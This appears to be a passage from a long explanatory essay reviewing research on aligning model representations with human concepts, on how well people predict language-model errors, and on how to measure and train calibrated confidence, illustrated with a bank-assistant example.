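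*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature* in November 2025, develops this approach into AligNet, a method that deals with a shortage of data. People have made millions of odd-one-out choices, but these cover only a few thousand images. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) explains that a powerful model trained directly on so few images fits them too closely and loses many of its earlier skills.

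The researchers therefore first built a teacher model. They kept a large image model's internal settings unchanged and trained a small extra layer on top to reproduce the human choices, including how uncertain people were about each set. The teacher agreed with people on 61.7% of choices it hadn't been trained on, compared with a highest possible score of about 66.7%.

The researchers then used the teacher's judgments in place of people's. They used its representations to sort a much larger collection of photographs into clusters, and repeatedly drew two images from one cluster and one from another. For each set of three, they recorded the teacher's probability that each pair was the most similar. This produced millions of synthetic judgments on about a million images.

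Finally, they trained other image models, the students, to reproduce those probabilities. Suppose the teacher gives the three pairs probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and a student gives them 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The training program calculates p × ln(p/q) for each pair, where p is the teacher's probability and q is the student's, and adds up the results. The total here is 0.34, and it would be zero if the student matched the teacher exactly. The program adjusts the student's settings to reduce the total, with a penalty for moving them too far from where they started.

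To test the student models, the researchers collected new judgments from 473 people. On sets of images from broadly different categories, the models agreed with people 36% to 57% of the time before the training and 66% to 69% afterwards, which is more than the 62% agreement among people. This is possible because the researchers compared each model with the majority answer, and individuals often depart from the majority. Google's commercial models Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as the better image models before training and clearly worse than the student models after it.

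The students also became better at classifying images. In tests that gave a model one labelled example of each category, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 cases, and one model's accuracy on a set of pet photographs rose to 2.7 times its earlier level. All the models improved on tests where the images showed different varieties of a category from those in training. On ImageNet-A, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. Muttenthaler and colleagues report that this improvement is comparable to that from the best methods designed specifically for robustness, so human-like structure is not the only way to achieve it.

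Some of the gain may come from the teacher's general ability, since each student learned from a large, capable model. Sucholutsky and Griffiths noticed that training one model on another's outputs seems to make the trained model both more human-like and better at learning from few examples. The 2023 experiments improved models using human judgments and no stronger teacher, so human judgments can help, but it's hard to say how much of AligNet's improvement is due to them.

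AligNet also changed where the models were uncertain. The researchers treated a model as uncertain when it rated the three pairs in a set as about equally similar, and they used people's response times as a sign of human uncertainty. After training, the models tended to be less certain about the sets that people took longer over. For the broad categories, the correlation between model uncertainty and response time rose from between −0.01 and 0.18 to between 0.48 and 0.51. These correlations don't show whether a model is less confident when it is wrong, which a customer would want to know, and people's own confidence is not always a good guide to that.

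These experiments mainly test one component of reliability, robustness, and the results are good. They don't test whether a model repeats its answers or whether people can predict its errors. Predictable errors were a large part of the case for shared concepts, and a model can become more accurate on difficult photographs while its remaining errors stay just as hard to predict.

### What happens with language models

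Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect that language models have a similar weakness. Next-word training mainly teaches a model to tell likely words apart, and teaches it less about how they relate to unlikely ones. It also treats synonyms as competitors, so if a text contains "mom" and the model gives most of its probability to "mother", training counts that largely as an error. Two studies from 2026 try to correct this by rewarding a model for any word that expresses the right concept.

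In *Beyond Tokens*, Iyer, Somani and colleagues (2026) gave Meta's Llama-3-8B further training on about 8,000 sentences, accepting synonyms or broader terms in place of each noun. They report that this made the model more robust when it moved to a different kind of text, such as from YouTube comments to newspaper abstracts, as measured by how much probability it gave to the words that actually came next. Versions trained this way came first in 10 of 12 comparisons, but they made up eight of the ten versions compared, so they would be expected to win nine or ten times by chance.

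Iyer and colleagues also write that their models consistently beat ordinarily trained ones on seven benchmarks, but their detailed results don't support this. In one benchmark, the model must decide whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A version with ordinary training got the best score, 87%. Several concept-trained versions scored between 33% and 37%, little better than guessing, and no ordinary version scored that low.

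In *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens*, Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani (2026) ran a larger study with better controls, using nine open models with roughly 1 to 8 billion internal settings. For most nouns, verbs and adjectives in the training text, they took the model's 100 most likely words and kept those that could replace the original without changing the meaning. In "this sticker can be placed here", for example, "attached" and "put" would also work. If a model gives "placed" a probability of 0.20, "attached" 0.15 and "put" 0.10, ordinary training penalises it by −ln(0.20), or 1.61. Concept training adds the three probabilities and penalises it by −ln(0.45), or 0.80, so the model is penalised less for spreading its probability over words that mean the same thing.

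The concept-trained models matched human judgments of how similar two sentences are more closely than models with ordinary training on the same text. They also beat models trained with random words in place of the synonyms, so the improvement did not come merely from accepting more answers. They did better than models with ordinary training on multiple-choice questions about science and facts, but no better on questions about physical and everyday common sense.

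That last result bears on Dickson's worry about LaMDA. He thought that models did not get common sense from text, and making these models' representations more human-like did not give it to them either. Zhang and colleagues suggest that common sense depends on unstated expectations about physical situations, which lists of synonyms don't capture. The method may therefore be wrong for this problem, and human-like representations might still help with it.

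Neither study tested a commercial assistant. Zhang and colleagues used small models that had not been trained to follow instructions, and did not examine how the models behave when generating open-ended text. They say the severity of problems such as hallucination in their models is unknown, and they advise users always to check the output. A better representation of "fee" also wouldn't stop a bank's assistant from quoting the wrong fee if it relied on an outdated list.

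The Gemini results also show that companies sell capable models whose representations are not the most human-like. More human-like representations might still make those models more reliable. But the improvements in image models are not a good enough reason for a bank to prefer the more human-like of two assistants when it could test both on its customers' questions.

### Judging a model by its conduct

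Nick Chater, a behavioural scientist, and Simon Myers, a professor of mathematical genomics, think that practical trust depends mainly on conduct. Writing for Warwick Business School, they point out that people can't inspect one another's brains, so they ask for reasons, change an assumption to see whether the answer changes, and notice when someone contradicts what they said yesterday. Trust grows through repeated exchanges like these. Chater and Myers want people to question AI systems in the same way, and to keep doing so once the systems are in use.

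The comparison between models and people has limits. Rane and colleagues start from the point that people trust each other partly because they have the same kind of mind and body. When someone explains a decision, listeners assume the explanation has something to do with how the person reached it, but a language model's explanation may have no reliable connection to the calculation behind its answer. Chater and Myers reply that people also often invent explanations after the fact, and that human trust survives because people test explanations instead of just accepting them.

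This is a good reply to anyone who demands to see inside a model before using it, but it does less to show that questioning will reveal an error. If a customer asked the bank's assistant whether its answer would change if she had opened the account last month, its reply might be consistent with its first answer because both came from the same outdated document. Chater and Myers warn that a system could pass all such checks and still be unreliable in ways that matter. Questioning also takes time, and if it takes as long as calling the bank, the customer could call instead. The bank is better placed to question the assistant because it can ask it thousands of questions and compare the replies with its actual terms.

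Human-like representations matter mainly for questions that the bank hasn't tested, and so far the evidence that they help with such questions comes mostly from photographs. A model with human-like concepts may also copy human errors.

The risk of copying human flaws grows as a model's representations get closer to people's. Muttenthaler and colleagues warn that human judgment is full of flaws and contradictions, so a perfect match may not be desirable. Sucholutsky and Griffiths note that aligned models may reproduce or amplify social biases in the human data. These data are also usually averages over many people, so a model may match the average without matching any particular customer.

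Human-like mistakes can also be harder to catch. A bank clerk who knows that customers often confuse two kinds of account will watch for the same mistake from an assistant. But if the clerk also confuses them, the assistant's wrong answer will look right. Suppose the clerk and the assistant each get 5% of questions wrong. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on the same question only 0.25% of the time. If they make exactly the same errors, both will be wrong 5% of the time, and the clerk will catch none of the assistant's mistakes.

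## Can people tell where a model will succeed or fail?

A clerk who checks only some of an assistant's answers has to guess which ones are likely to be wrong. A customer makes a similar guess when she decides what to ask. If the assistant gives her the correct overdraft fee, she may conclude that it knows about fees, banking in general, or even tax. If she overestimates what it knows, she will ask it questions it can't answer, and it will be right less often for her than in the bank's tests.

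In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) use the term "human generalisation function" for the way people predict a model's performance on one question from its answer to another. The function takes a question, the model's answer to it and a second question, and returns the probability people then give that the model will answer the second question correctly.

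### Performance on the questions people choose

In an ordinary test, the tester fixes the questions in advance. Let p(x) be the share of the test that consists of question x, and let t(x, f(x)) be 1 if model f answers x correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The model's score is

Σ p(x) × t(x, f(x)).

Vafa and colleagues replace p(x) with h(x | f), the share of question x among the questions that people choose to put to model f. They call the result human-deployed performance:

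Σ h(x | f) × t(x, f(x)).

The model now affects the score both through the answers it gets right and through people's beliefs about it, which determine the questions they ask it.

In their example, two models both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. The second model does at least as well as the first on any fixed test. But a user who tries the first model may work out that it can only do arithmetic and use it only for that, while a user who sees the second solve a multivariable problem may assume that it can do all mathematics.

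Suppose, for illustration, that each user has 30 questions of each of three kinds. The first user asks 30 questions and gets 30 right answers, so human-deployed performance is 100%. The second user, who has a more capable model, asks all 90 and gets 60 right answers, so human-deployed performance is lower, at 67%.

The second user still has twice as many right answers as the first. She has 30 more right answers, along with 30 wrong ones, so she is worse off only if a wrong answer harms her more than a right one helps, which is likely in banking or medicine. Human-deployed performance leaves out the questions that people don't give the model, so a low score doesn't always mean that the user is worse off.

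The paper also proves that a reversal is possible for any such pair of models, provided that the stronger one makes at least one mistake and the weaker one gets at least one question right. The proof works by giving the stronger model only a question it gets wrong, so it shows that people's choices can reverse the ranking but not how often they do. Measuring that requires data on what people infer.

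### What people infer from one answer

Vafa and colleagues ran a survey on the online platform Prolific. Each participant first estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly. The participant then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The questions came from two standard tests of language models and covered 79 tasks, ranging from law and chemistry to logic puzzles.

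For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one did not change anyone's estimate of how it would do on the other. Seeing a model answer a question about a television sitcom, for example, gives people little reason to change their view of its arithmetic. The researchers therefore trained the language model BERT to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and used more of those pairs in later rounds. The resulting 18,972 judgments include a much larger share of such pairs than random selection would have produced.

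People's inferences were fairly predictable. Given one pair that changed people's estimates and one that didn't, BERT would identify the one that did 81% of the time. A simpler program, given only whether the model's first answer was correct, would do so 60% of the time. On average, BERT predicted a 46% chance that people would revise an estimate after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one, which suggests that they learn more from failures. One participant who explained their reasoning wrote, "This question is just math, it should know".

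People often go wrong when they use a model's success on one question to predict how it will do on another. After seeing Llama-2 70B, an open model from Meta, calculate an economic quantity correctly, people became more confident that it could do a basic sum, but it got the sum wrong. The same model correctly tracked players swapping positions in a football team, then failed on an almost identical puzzle.

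### When mistakes are costly

Vafa and colleagues then compared people's expectations with the answers of eight models: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, three sizes of Llama-2, and the small open models Alpaca, Mistral Instruct and StripedHyena Nous. Their score rewards high belief in right answers and low belief in wrong ones. If b is the believed chance of a right answer, a right answer earns b points and a wrong one earns α × (1 − b), where α is the weight given to wrong answers. They divide the total by the highest possible total, so a perfect score is 1.

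The weight α reflects how much a wrong answer matters. It is 1 for someone who uses a model only when she thinks it has at least a 50% chance of being right, and 99 for someone who requires a 99% chance. The table gives the scores of four of the models at different thresholds.

| Model | 50% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
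| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 has the best score of the eight models at 50% and 90%. Alpaca, one of the smallest, is ahead at 95%, and GPT-4 comes last at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that when mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models can do worse on the questions people choose for them, because people become overconfident in these models.

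The evidence for this is weak. At 99%, the best and worst models' scores differ by only 0.013. The beliefs are also BERT's predictions of what people would think, since nobody asked people about these particular answers. The score also includes questions where the believed chance is too low for the person to use the model. With an α of 99, the score depends almost entirely on how much people believe in wrong answers. The scores imply an average belief of about 62% in GPT-4's wrong answers and 61% in Alpaca's, and someone who requires 99% wouldn't act on either.

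GPT-4's lead at 50% also needs careful interpretation. Someone who gave every answer from every model a 60% chance of being right would score 0.56 with a model that is right 80% of the time and 0.48 with one that is right 40% of the time, without being able to tell which answers were right. The figures mainly suggest that people were no better at predicting GPT-4's errors than those of a much weaker model.

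A smaller experiment compared predictions about models with predictions about people. Participants saw answers to chemistry questions and logic puzzles without knowing whether a person or an AI system had given them. When they were confident that the next answer would be right, it was right more often if it came from a person. This gives some support to Dickson's view that people predict other people better because they are alike. But the experiment covered only two tasks, and the human answers came from 15 people.

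### Errors on easy tasks

People usually expect anyone who can solve a hard problem to solve an easier one of the same kind. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) examined whether this holds for language models. They tested 32 models from three families, including GPT-4, all released between 2020 and 2023. The models did five kinds of task: sums, anagrams, questions about nearby cities, science questions, and everyday edits such as putting a list of medicines in alphabetical order. Each item had a difficulty score from 0 to 100, based on people's estimates of how likely an average person was to fail it. Adding 24,427 and 7,120 scores about 35, and unscrambling "efe" scores 18.

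The models made more errors on items that people found harder, so human difficulty is a useful guide to where a model will fail. But Zhou and colleagues found almost no cases where a model got everything right below some level of difficulty, so users could rarely avoid errors by keeping to easier items. None of Meta's LLaMA models reached 60% accuracy even on the easiest items. GPT-4 was almost perfect on science questions up to medium difficulty, but overall it improved on GPT-3.5 Turbo mainly on medium and hard items.

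They suggest that training may be partly responsible. Developers add more difficult examples to the training data and aim for high benchmark scores, and a model can raise its score by solving more hard problems while still missing some easy ones.

Errors on easy items would do less harm if people noticed them. In a second experiment, participants saw models' outputs and marked each as correct, incorrect or avoiding the question, or said they were unsure. The models made few errors, and people missed few of them, only on easy sums and a wider range of anagrams. These answers are also the easiest to check, since anyone can compare the letters of an anagram with those of the proposed word. People recognised when a question was hard but still often accepted a wrong answer to it. Most participants were not experts, so a bank clerk might do better with questions about the bank's own accounts.

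In a separate document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues give examples from models that were released too late for the study. OpenAI's o1-preview unscrambled "tnelcccerneiumleoes" into "electroluminescence", but for "myyum" it answered "mummy" instead of "yummy". The researchers picked these examples to make their point, so we can tell from them that such errors still happened, but not how often.

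*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) suggests that errors on easy tasks don't put people off using an AI tool any more than errors on hard tasks do. In the experiment, 577 people saw an AI tool draw ten diagrams. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on a new diagram, which would earn them 50 cents if the tool succeeded.

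Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. People who had seen errors on simple diagrams bid an average of 23 cents, and those who had seen errors on complex ones bid 25 cents, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The researchers had expected a larger gap because earlier studies found that people judge a system less accurate when it fails at something easy.

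The bids also fell surprisingly little when the tool's success rate in the demonstrations dropped from 90% to 50%. A participant maximising her average winnings should bid 50 cents times the chance of success, so the bids imply that people's estimates of that chance fell from 54% to 42%. However, participants had to write the instructions for the new diagram themselves, and some may have doubted their own ability more than the tool's.

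Anthis and colleagues think people may accept a machine whose errors are unlike a person's, as they accept calculators, if they can learn where it fails. The errors in their experiment followed a simple rule that participants could easily spot, but a bank's AI assistant may make errors that follow no rule a customer could work out.

### Carrying beliefs from one task to the next

A general assistant makes this harder to learn because it does many different things. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people worked with a simulated assistant on three tasks. The assistant was right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning trips and 90% when answering questions about pictures. Each task had ten rounds, and the order of the tasks varied. In each round, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let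 the assistant answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated the assistant's chance of being right next time.

Participants carried their opinion of the assistant from one task to the next. If someone finished a task with an estimate 10 points higher, their starting estimate for the next task was about 3 points higher. The researchers treat any carryover as irrational because the tasks are unrelated. That seems too strict, since the same assistant did all three tasks, and seeing it fail at one gives people some reason to doubt it at another. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) gives better evidence of a mistake, because people in that study expected an AI's different abilities to be closely related even after seeing evidence that they weren't.

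Within each task, people learned too slowly. Biswas and colleagues compared their estimates with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. In the form used here, the estimate should change by

(outcome − estimate) / (n + t),

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, t is the number of answers seen so far, and n expresses how firmly the person held the original estimate. Suppose a customer thinks that an assistant is right 80% of the time, and holds this view as firmly as if she had already seen four answers. After one wrong answer, her estimate should change by (0 − 0.8) / (4 + 1), or −16 points, to 64%. Participants moved in the right direction but only about half as far, which in this case would leave her at about 72%.

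These estimates strongly influenced how many rounds participants handed over to the assistant. They handed over more when they thought it was accurate, and fewer when they were confident in their own ability. Learning is probably even slower outside the laboratory, because participants saw the correct answer after every round, whereas a bank's customer may never find out that an answer was wrong.

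Beliefs about accuracy are only one influence on which tasks people give to AI. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that people used AI on 38% of easy tasks (predicted: 20%) and 57% of difficult ones (predicted: 46%). People apparently hand over easy work more often than they expect to, perhaps without considering whether the model will get it right. If so, errors on easy tasks do more harm than people's own accounts of their AI use would suggest.

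### Does a very accurate model need to be predictable?

Vafa and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues tested models that are now several generations old, and Zhou and colleagues left out models that use tools or reason at length before answering. Some evidence suggests that stronger models' responses are easier to predict from their other responses. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), a statistical program made such predictions, for example predicting a model's decisions from its stated probabilities, and did much worse with less capable models. But the program predicted what a model would do, not whether it would be right, and a customer has neither the program nor the data it needs.

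Better models also make fewer errors, so it may no longer matter whether people can foresee them. The savings example from the beginning shows when this is true. A wrong answer cost the customer $200 and a check cost her $5. If the assistant is wrong 1% of the time and she can't tell when, it is cheapest for her never to check, and she loses an average of $2 per question. If she could foresee every error, she would check only that 1% and spend an average of 5 cents per question. Foreseeing errors would therefore save her up to $1.95 per question. The table repeats the calculation for other error rates and for a loss of $20,000.

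| Share of answers that are wrong | Value of foresight, $200 loss | Value of foresight, $20,000 loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $4.75 | $4.75 |
| 1% | $1.95 | $4.95 |
| 0.1% | $0.20 | $5.00 |

A lower error rate can make up for not knowing which answers are wrong, but how low it must be depends on how much a mistake costs. Once only one answer in a thousand is wrong, a customer who would lose $200 from a mistake gains little from knowing which answers to check, because she can act on everything the assistant tells her, as she does with a calculator. If a mistake would lose her $20,000, she still has to check every answer, so knowing which ones to check would save her almost the whole cost of checking.

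The error rate that matters to a user is the one for the kinds of questions she asks, which may be higher than the model's average. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found that five models answered almost all structured questions correctly. Their errors were concentrated in questions that required calculating probabilities or involved changing scientific knowledge. A genetic counsellor who mainly used the models to calculate risks would therefore see a higher error rate than the average. If she knew about the pattern, she could check those answers and accept more of the others, but the study did not test whether users could anticipate it. On the hardest questions, models from different companies also gave the same wrong answers, so asking a second model might not have exposed the mistake.

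A lower error rate can also lead people to check less carefully. Suppose a bank's assistant is wrong 5% of the time, and a clerk checks every answer and catches nine in ten errors. Then 0.5% of answers reach customers with a mistake. If the bank installs a version that is wrong 1% of the time and the clerk stops checking, that share doubles to 1%.

*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) analyses this problem mathematically. In its model, a worker divides limited time between doing each project carefully and taking on more projects. If she judges the AI correctly, a larger AI always raises the total she achieves. If she overrates it, she puts too little effort into each project, and over some range a larger AI lowers the total. If she underrates it, the total still rises with the AI's size, but more slowly. Qi and Wang have no data on how often real workplaces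 fall into the harmful range. They also cite work by Bastani and Cachon, which found that a more reliable AI can make it harder for an employer to keep people vigilant, even though vigilance still matters when errors are serious.

An individual customer is unlikely to learn a very accurate assistant's weak points from experience. If the assistant gets one answer in a thousand wrong and she asks it one question a week, she will wait about 19 years on average for the first error. A bank whose assistant answers a million questions a month will have about 1,000 errors to study each month. The bank can restrict the assistant to subjects on which it has done well, which changes the h in human-deployed performance without changing the model. It could also show customers the model's confidence in each answer, but this would help only if confidence is lower for wrong answers.

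## Does a model know when it is likely to be wrong?

Suppose a bank wants to show customers a confidence figure beside each answer, and compares two assistants that each get 90 of 100 questions right. Assistant A's figure is always 90%. Assistant B's figure is 100% for 80 answers, all of which are right, and 50% for the other 20, half of which are right. Both assistants are perfectly calibrated, because the share of right answers at each confidence level matches the figure.

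B is more useful than A. In the savings example, where a check costs $5 and a wrong answer costs $200, a customer should act on an answer without checking it only if it has a better than 97.5% chance of being right. A's customers therefore have to check all 100 answers, which costs $500. B's customers check only 20, which costs $100, and lose nothing on the other 80.

### Three ways to score confidence

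*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes the usual measures of calibration. Each requires only a confidence figure for every answer and a judgment of whether that answer is right.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, such as 80% to 90%. For each bin it takes the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers. It then averages the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

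ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share right in bin b − average confidence in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in the bin and N is the total. A and B both have an ECE of zero, so this measure can't tell them apart. Any model would score close to zero if it always stated its average accuracy. The result also depends on where researchers draw the bins, since overconfidence and underconfidence within one bin cancel out.

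The Brier score is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²,

where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. A scores (90 × 0.1² + 10 × 0.9²) / 100 = 0.09. B loses nothing on its 80 certain answers and scores (20 × 0.5²) / 100 = 0.05.

A model can't improve its expected Brier score by misstating its confidence. If an answer has a true chance q of being right, the expected score is

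q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²,

which is lowest when p equals q. The term q(1 − q) remains even then, and it is largest when q is 50%. An honest model therefore gets a worse score on questions where its answers are toss-ups than on questions it nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Model A gives every answer the same confidence, so its AUROC is 0.5, no better than a coin toss. Model B's 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones make 900 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 800 of them and the two tie in the other 100, so B's AUROC is (800 + 50) / 900, or about 0.94.

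AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence figures. If B's 20 doubtful answers were marked 98% instead of 50%, its AUROC would still be 0.94, but customers would act on every answer and lose $2,000 on the ten wrong ones. For this reason, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment than calibration. But a bank with good records would notice that answers marked 98% are right only half the time, and could show customers 50% instead. Records would not help the bank separate A's right answers from its wrong ones, because they all carry the same figure. Discrimination may therefore be more valuable than calibration to a company that can keep such records.

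### Where the figure comes from

One possible measure of whether a model is likely to be wrong is the probability of each token in its answer, which the model already computes when generating text. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer, so three tokens at 0.9 each give about 0.73. This makes long answers less probable than short ones, so researchers often correct for length by taking the nth root, where n is the number of tokens. In this example, the cube root brings the figure back to 0.9.

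Token probabilities apply to a particular wording, though, so each wording may have a low probability even when the model hardly ever gives a different answer. For example, it may divide the probability between "there is no charge" and "it's free". Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) encountered a further problem in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, which arises when models reason before answering. Once a model has written in its reasoning that the answer should be C, the letter C is almost certain to come next, so its high probability is little evidence that C is right. Many companies that sell models also don't give customers the token probabilities.

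Anyone can ask a model how sure it is. The model generates its answer, called verbalised confidence, like any other text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model has learned how people express confidence, but not how often they are right when they do. It adds that even an informative self-assessment gets worse when conditions change.

Another method is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with verbalised confidence on 99 trivia questions. Each model stated its confidence along with its answer, then estimated the probability that the answer was right in a separate request. It also answered the question three more times. The table gives the AUROC of each signal.

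| Signal | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.956 | 0.937 |
| Probability stated in a separate request | 0.920 | 0.959 |
| Agreement with three further answers | 0.765 | 0.790 |

The models nearly always gave higher confidence figures for right answers than for wrong ones, which is evidence against the view that stated confidence is only a manner of speaking. But DeepSeek Flash made only nine errors and Claude Sonnet 5 only eight, so the exact values could easily differ on another set of questions.

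Agreement did worse because the models repeated their mistakes. DeepSeek repeated four of its nine errors in all three further answers, and Sonnet repeated two of its eight. A bank that asks its assistant the same question four times may get the same wrong fee each time. Three repeats also allow only four scores, so many right and wrong answers get the same score. More repeats might work better.

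The wording of the request also affected the reported confidence. Meyer and colleagues kept the answers fixed and either reworded the request or asked for the chance that the answer was wrong. Reported confidence moved by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, and between 4% and 9% of answers crossed an 80% threshold. If a bank sends answers with confidence below 80% to a human, a small edit to its instructions could change which customers' answers it sends.

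Meyer and colleagues also had to correct the answer key. Automatic marking put the models' accuracy at 86% and 88%, which rose to about 91% and 92% after the researchers checked every answer marked wrong. In one case, the key listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, but the model had correctly answered eight. Marking a confident correct answer as wrong makes a model look overconfident, so faulty keys may explain some of the overconfidence reported in other studies.

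### Self-knowledge or a sense of difficulty

Researchers with access to a model's internal numbers can train a probe, a small program that uses those numbers to predict whether an answer is right, on labelled examples. They can also train a small addition to the model so that it gives more accurate estimates of how likely its answers are to be right. Neither method necessarily detects what the model knows about its own knowledge. The probe, for example, may learn only that questions about obscure people are hard.

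*Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge* (Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, 2026) describes a test to separate the effect of a model's knowledge on its confidence from the effect of a question's difficulty. The researchers took open models saved at several points during training and collected questions that one saved version answered correctly and another got wrong. Both versions get the same question, so its difficulty can't explain why only one answers correctly. A confidence estimate that follows the model's knowledge should be higher for the version that gets the answer right.

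Existing methods did much worse on questions where a model's versions differed than on the full set. One method, a more refined version of counting agreement, scores each answer by how much of the model's probability goes to answers with that meaning. When an open model called Marin 8B answered questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, this method's AUROC on all questions was 0.886, close to the 0.890 of an estimator trained on the versions under test. On the questions where the versions differed, the method scored 0.760 and the estimator 0.825. Even 0.760 may overstate how well the method works, because later versions are usually the ones that are right. On another set of trivia questions, a rule that always favoured the later version of Marin 8B scored 0.783.

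The paper also discusses work by Xiao and colleagues, who trained a separate model to predict other models' errors from only the question and the answer. The separate model's estimates were at least as well calibrated as the answering models' own. A confidence figure can therefore be accurate without being based on self-knowledge.

If an estimate of how likely an answer is to be right is good, a customer has no reason to care how the system produced it, but the method matters when the bank changes the model. Suppose the old version often got questions about inherited accounts wrong, and the new one has learned the rules. An estimator that relies on the difficulty of the question will still mark those answers as doubtful, and it will miss any subject on which the new version has become worse. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues found that training an estimator on several versions at once made it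 more sensitive to such changes, but they studied models that had not yet been trained as assistants.

### How training distorted confidence

The further training that follows next-word training has damaged calibration in the past. Before it, a model's token probabilities tend to be reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. This is partly because next-word training penalizes the model least, on average, when the probability it gives each word matches how often that word comes next.

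Training on human ratings can make a model's probabilities less well calibrated. Suppose a model's first choice is right on 70% of some group of questions. The model earns the most reward by giving that choice every time, so training pushes its probability towards 100%, even though it is still right only 70% of the time. OpenAI documented the effect of this training on calibration in its GPT-4 technical report, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense say that both this training and training on instructions hurt calibration even when accuracy improves. Michael and colleagues suggest that models also learn to sound sure if raters prefer replies that sound sure. Researchers then found that when some of these models were asked to state their confidence, the figures they gave were better calibrated than their token probabilities, which is one reason so much recent work uses verbalised confidence.

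Current reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before answering, also learn from automatic checks of their answers, and developers can add a reward for calibration to these checks. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examines why this works less well than it should. When three small open models answered mathematics questions, they gave a confidence below 50% for fewer than 5% of their answers, and their confidence clustered at the same few high values whether the answer was right or wrong.

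They then trained one of the models, Qwen3-8B, with the reward

z − (c − z)²,

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. A right answer at 90% earns 0.99. A wrong answer costs 0.81 at 90% confidence but only 0.01 at 10%, so the model has every incentive to lower its confidence when it is wrong. Its ECE fell during training, but its AUROC did not rise. The model was becoming more like assistant A, with a better average figure that separated right answers from wrong ones no better than before. Between an easier and a harder mathematics test, its accuracy dropped by 39.1% and its average confidence by only 9.7%.

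This happens because training can only reward confidence figures that the model states. The paper proves that the push towards or away from a figure shrinks in proportion to how rarely the model states it. If the model says 95% in 99 attempts out of 100, training can almost never reward it for saying 30%.

Their remedy is to teach the model to use a wider range of confidence levels before the later training. The model attempts each question 50 times, and the confidence target for each attempt is halfway between its success rate on that question and the result of that attempt, counted as 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If it solves a question 60% of the time, the target is 80% for a right attempt and 30% for a wrong one, which still averages 60% across all attempts. They then pick training examples evenly across the targets, and train the model to copy the reasoning only from right attempts.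 This improved both calibration and discrimination with all five versions of the later training that they tried, and accuracy stayed about the same.

### How well calibrated are commercial models?

The most direct evidence on commercial models comes from *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026). They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and put each one three times to 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A quarter of the questions were about physical situations, such as where a marble ends up when someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over. Another quarter were calculations, and another asked for a particular word in a well-known book. The rest had practically unknowable answers, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026.

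Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. One human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. Google's small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367, although it was among the newest models in the study.

The researchers compare these scores with 0.1875, the expected score for someone who guesses among the four options and always states 25%. Five of the 15 models did worse. This comparison is harsher than it looks, because someone who is right half the time and always states 50% gets 0.25, a worse Brier score than the guesser's. A fairer comparison is with the score each model would have had if it had always stated its own average accuracy, as assistant A does. That score, shown in the last column of the table, is the accuracy multiplied by one minus the accuracy.

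| | Accuracy | Brier score | Score if it always stated its accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
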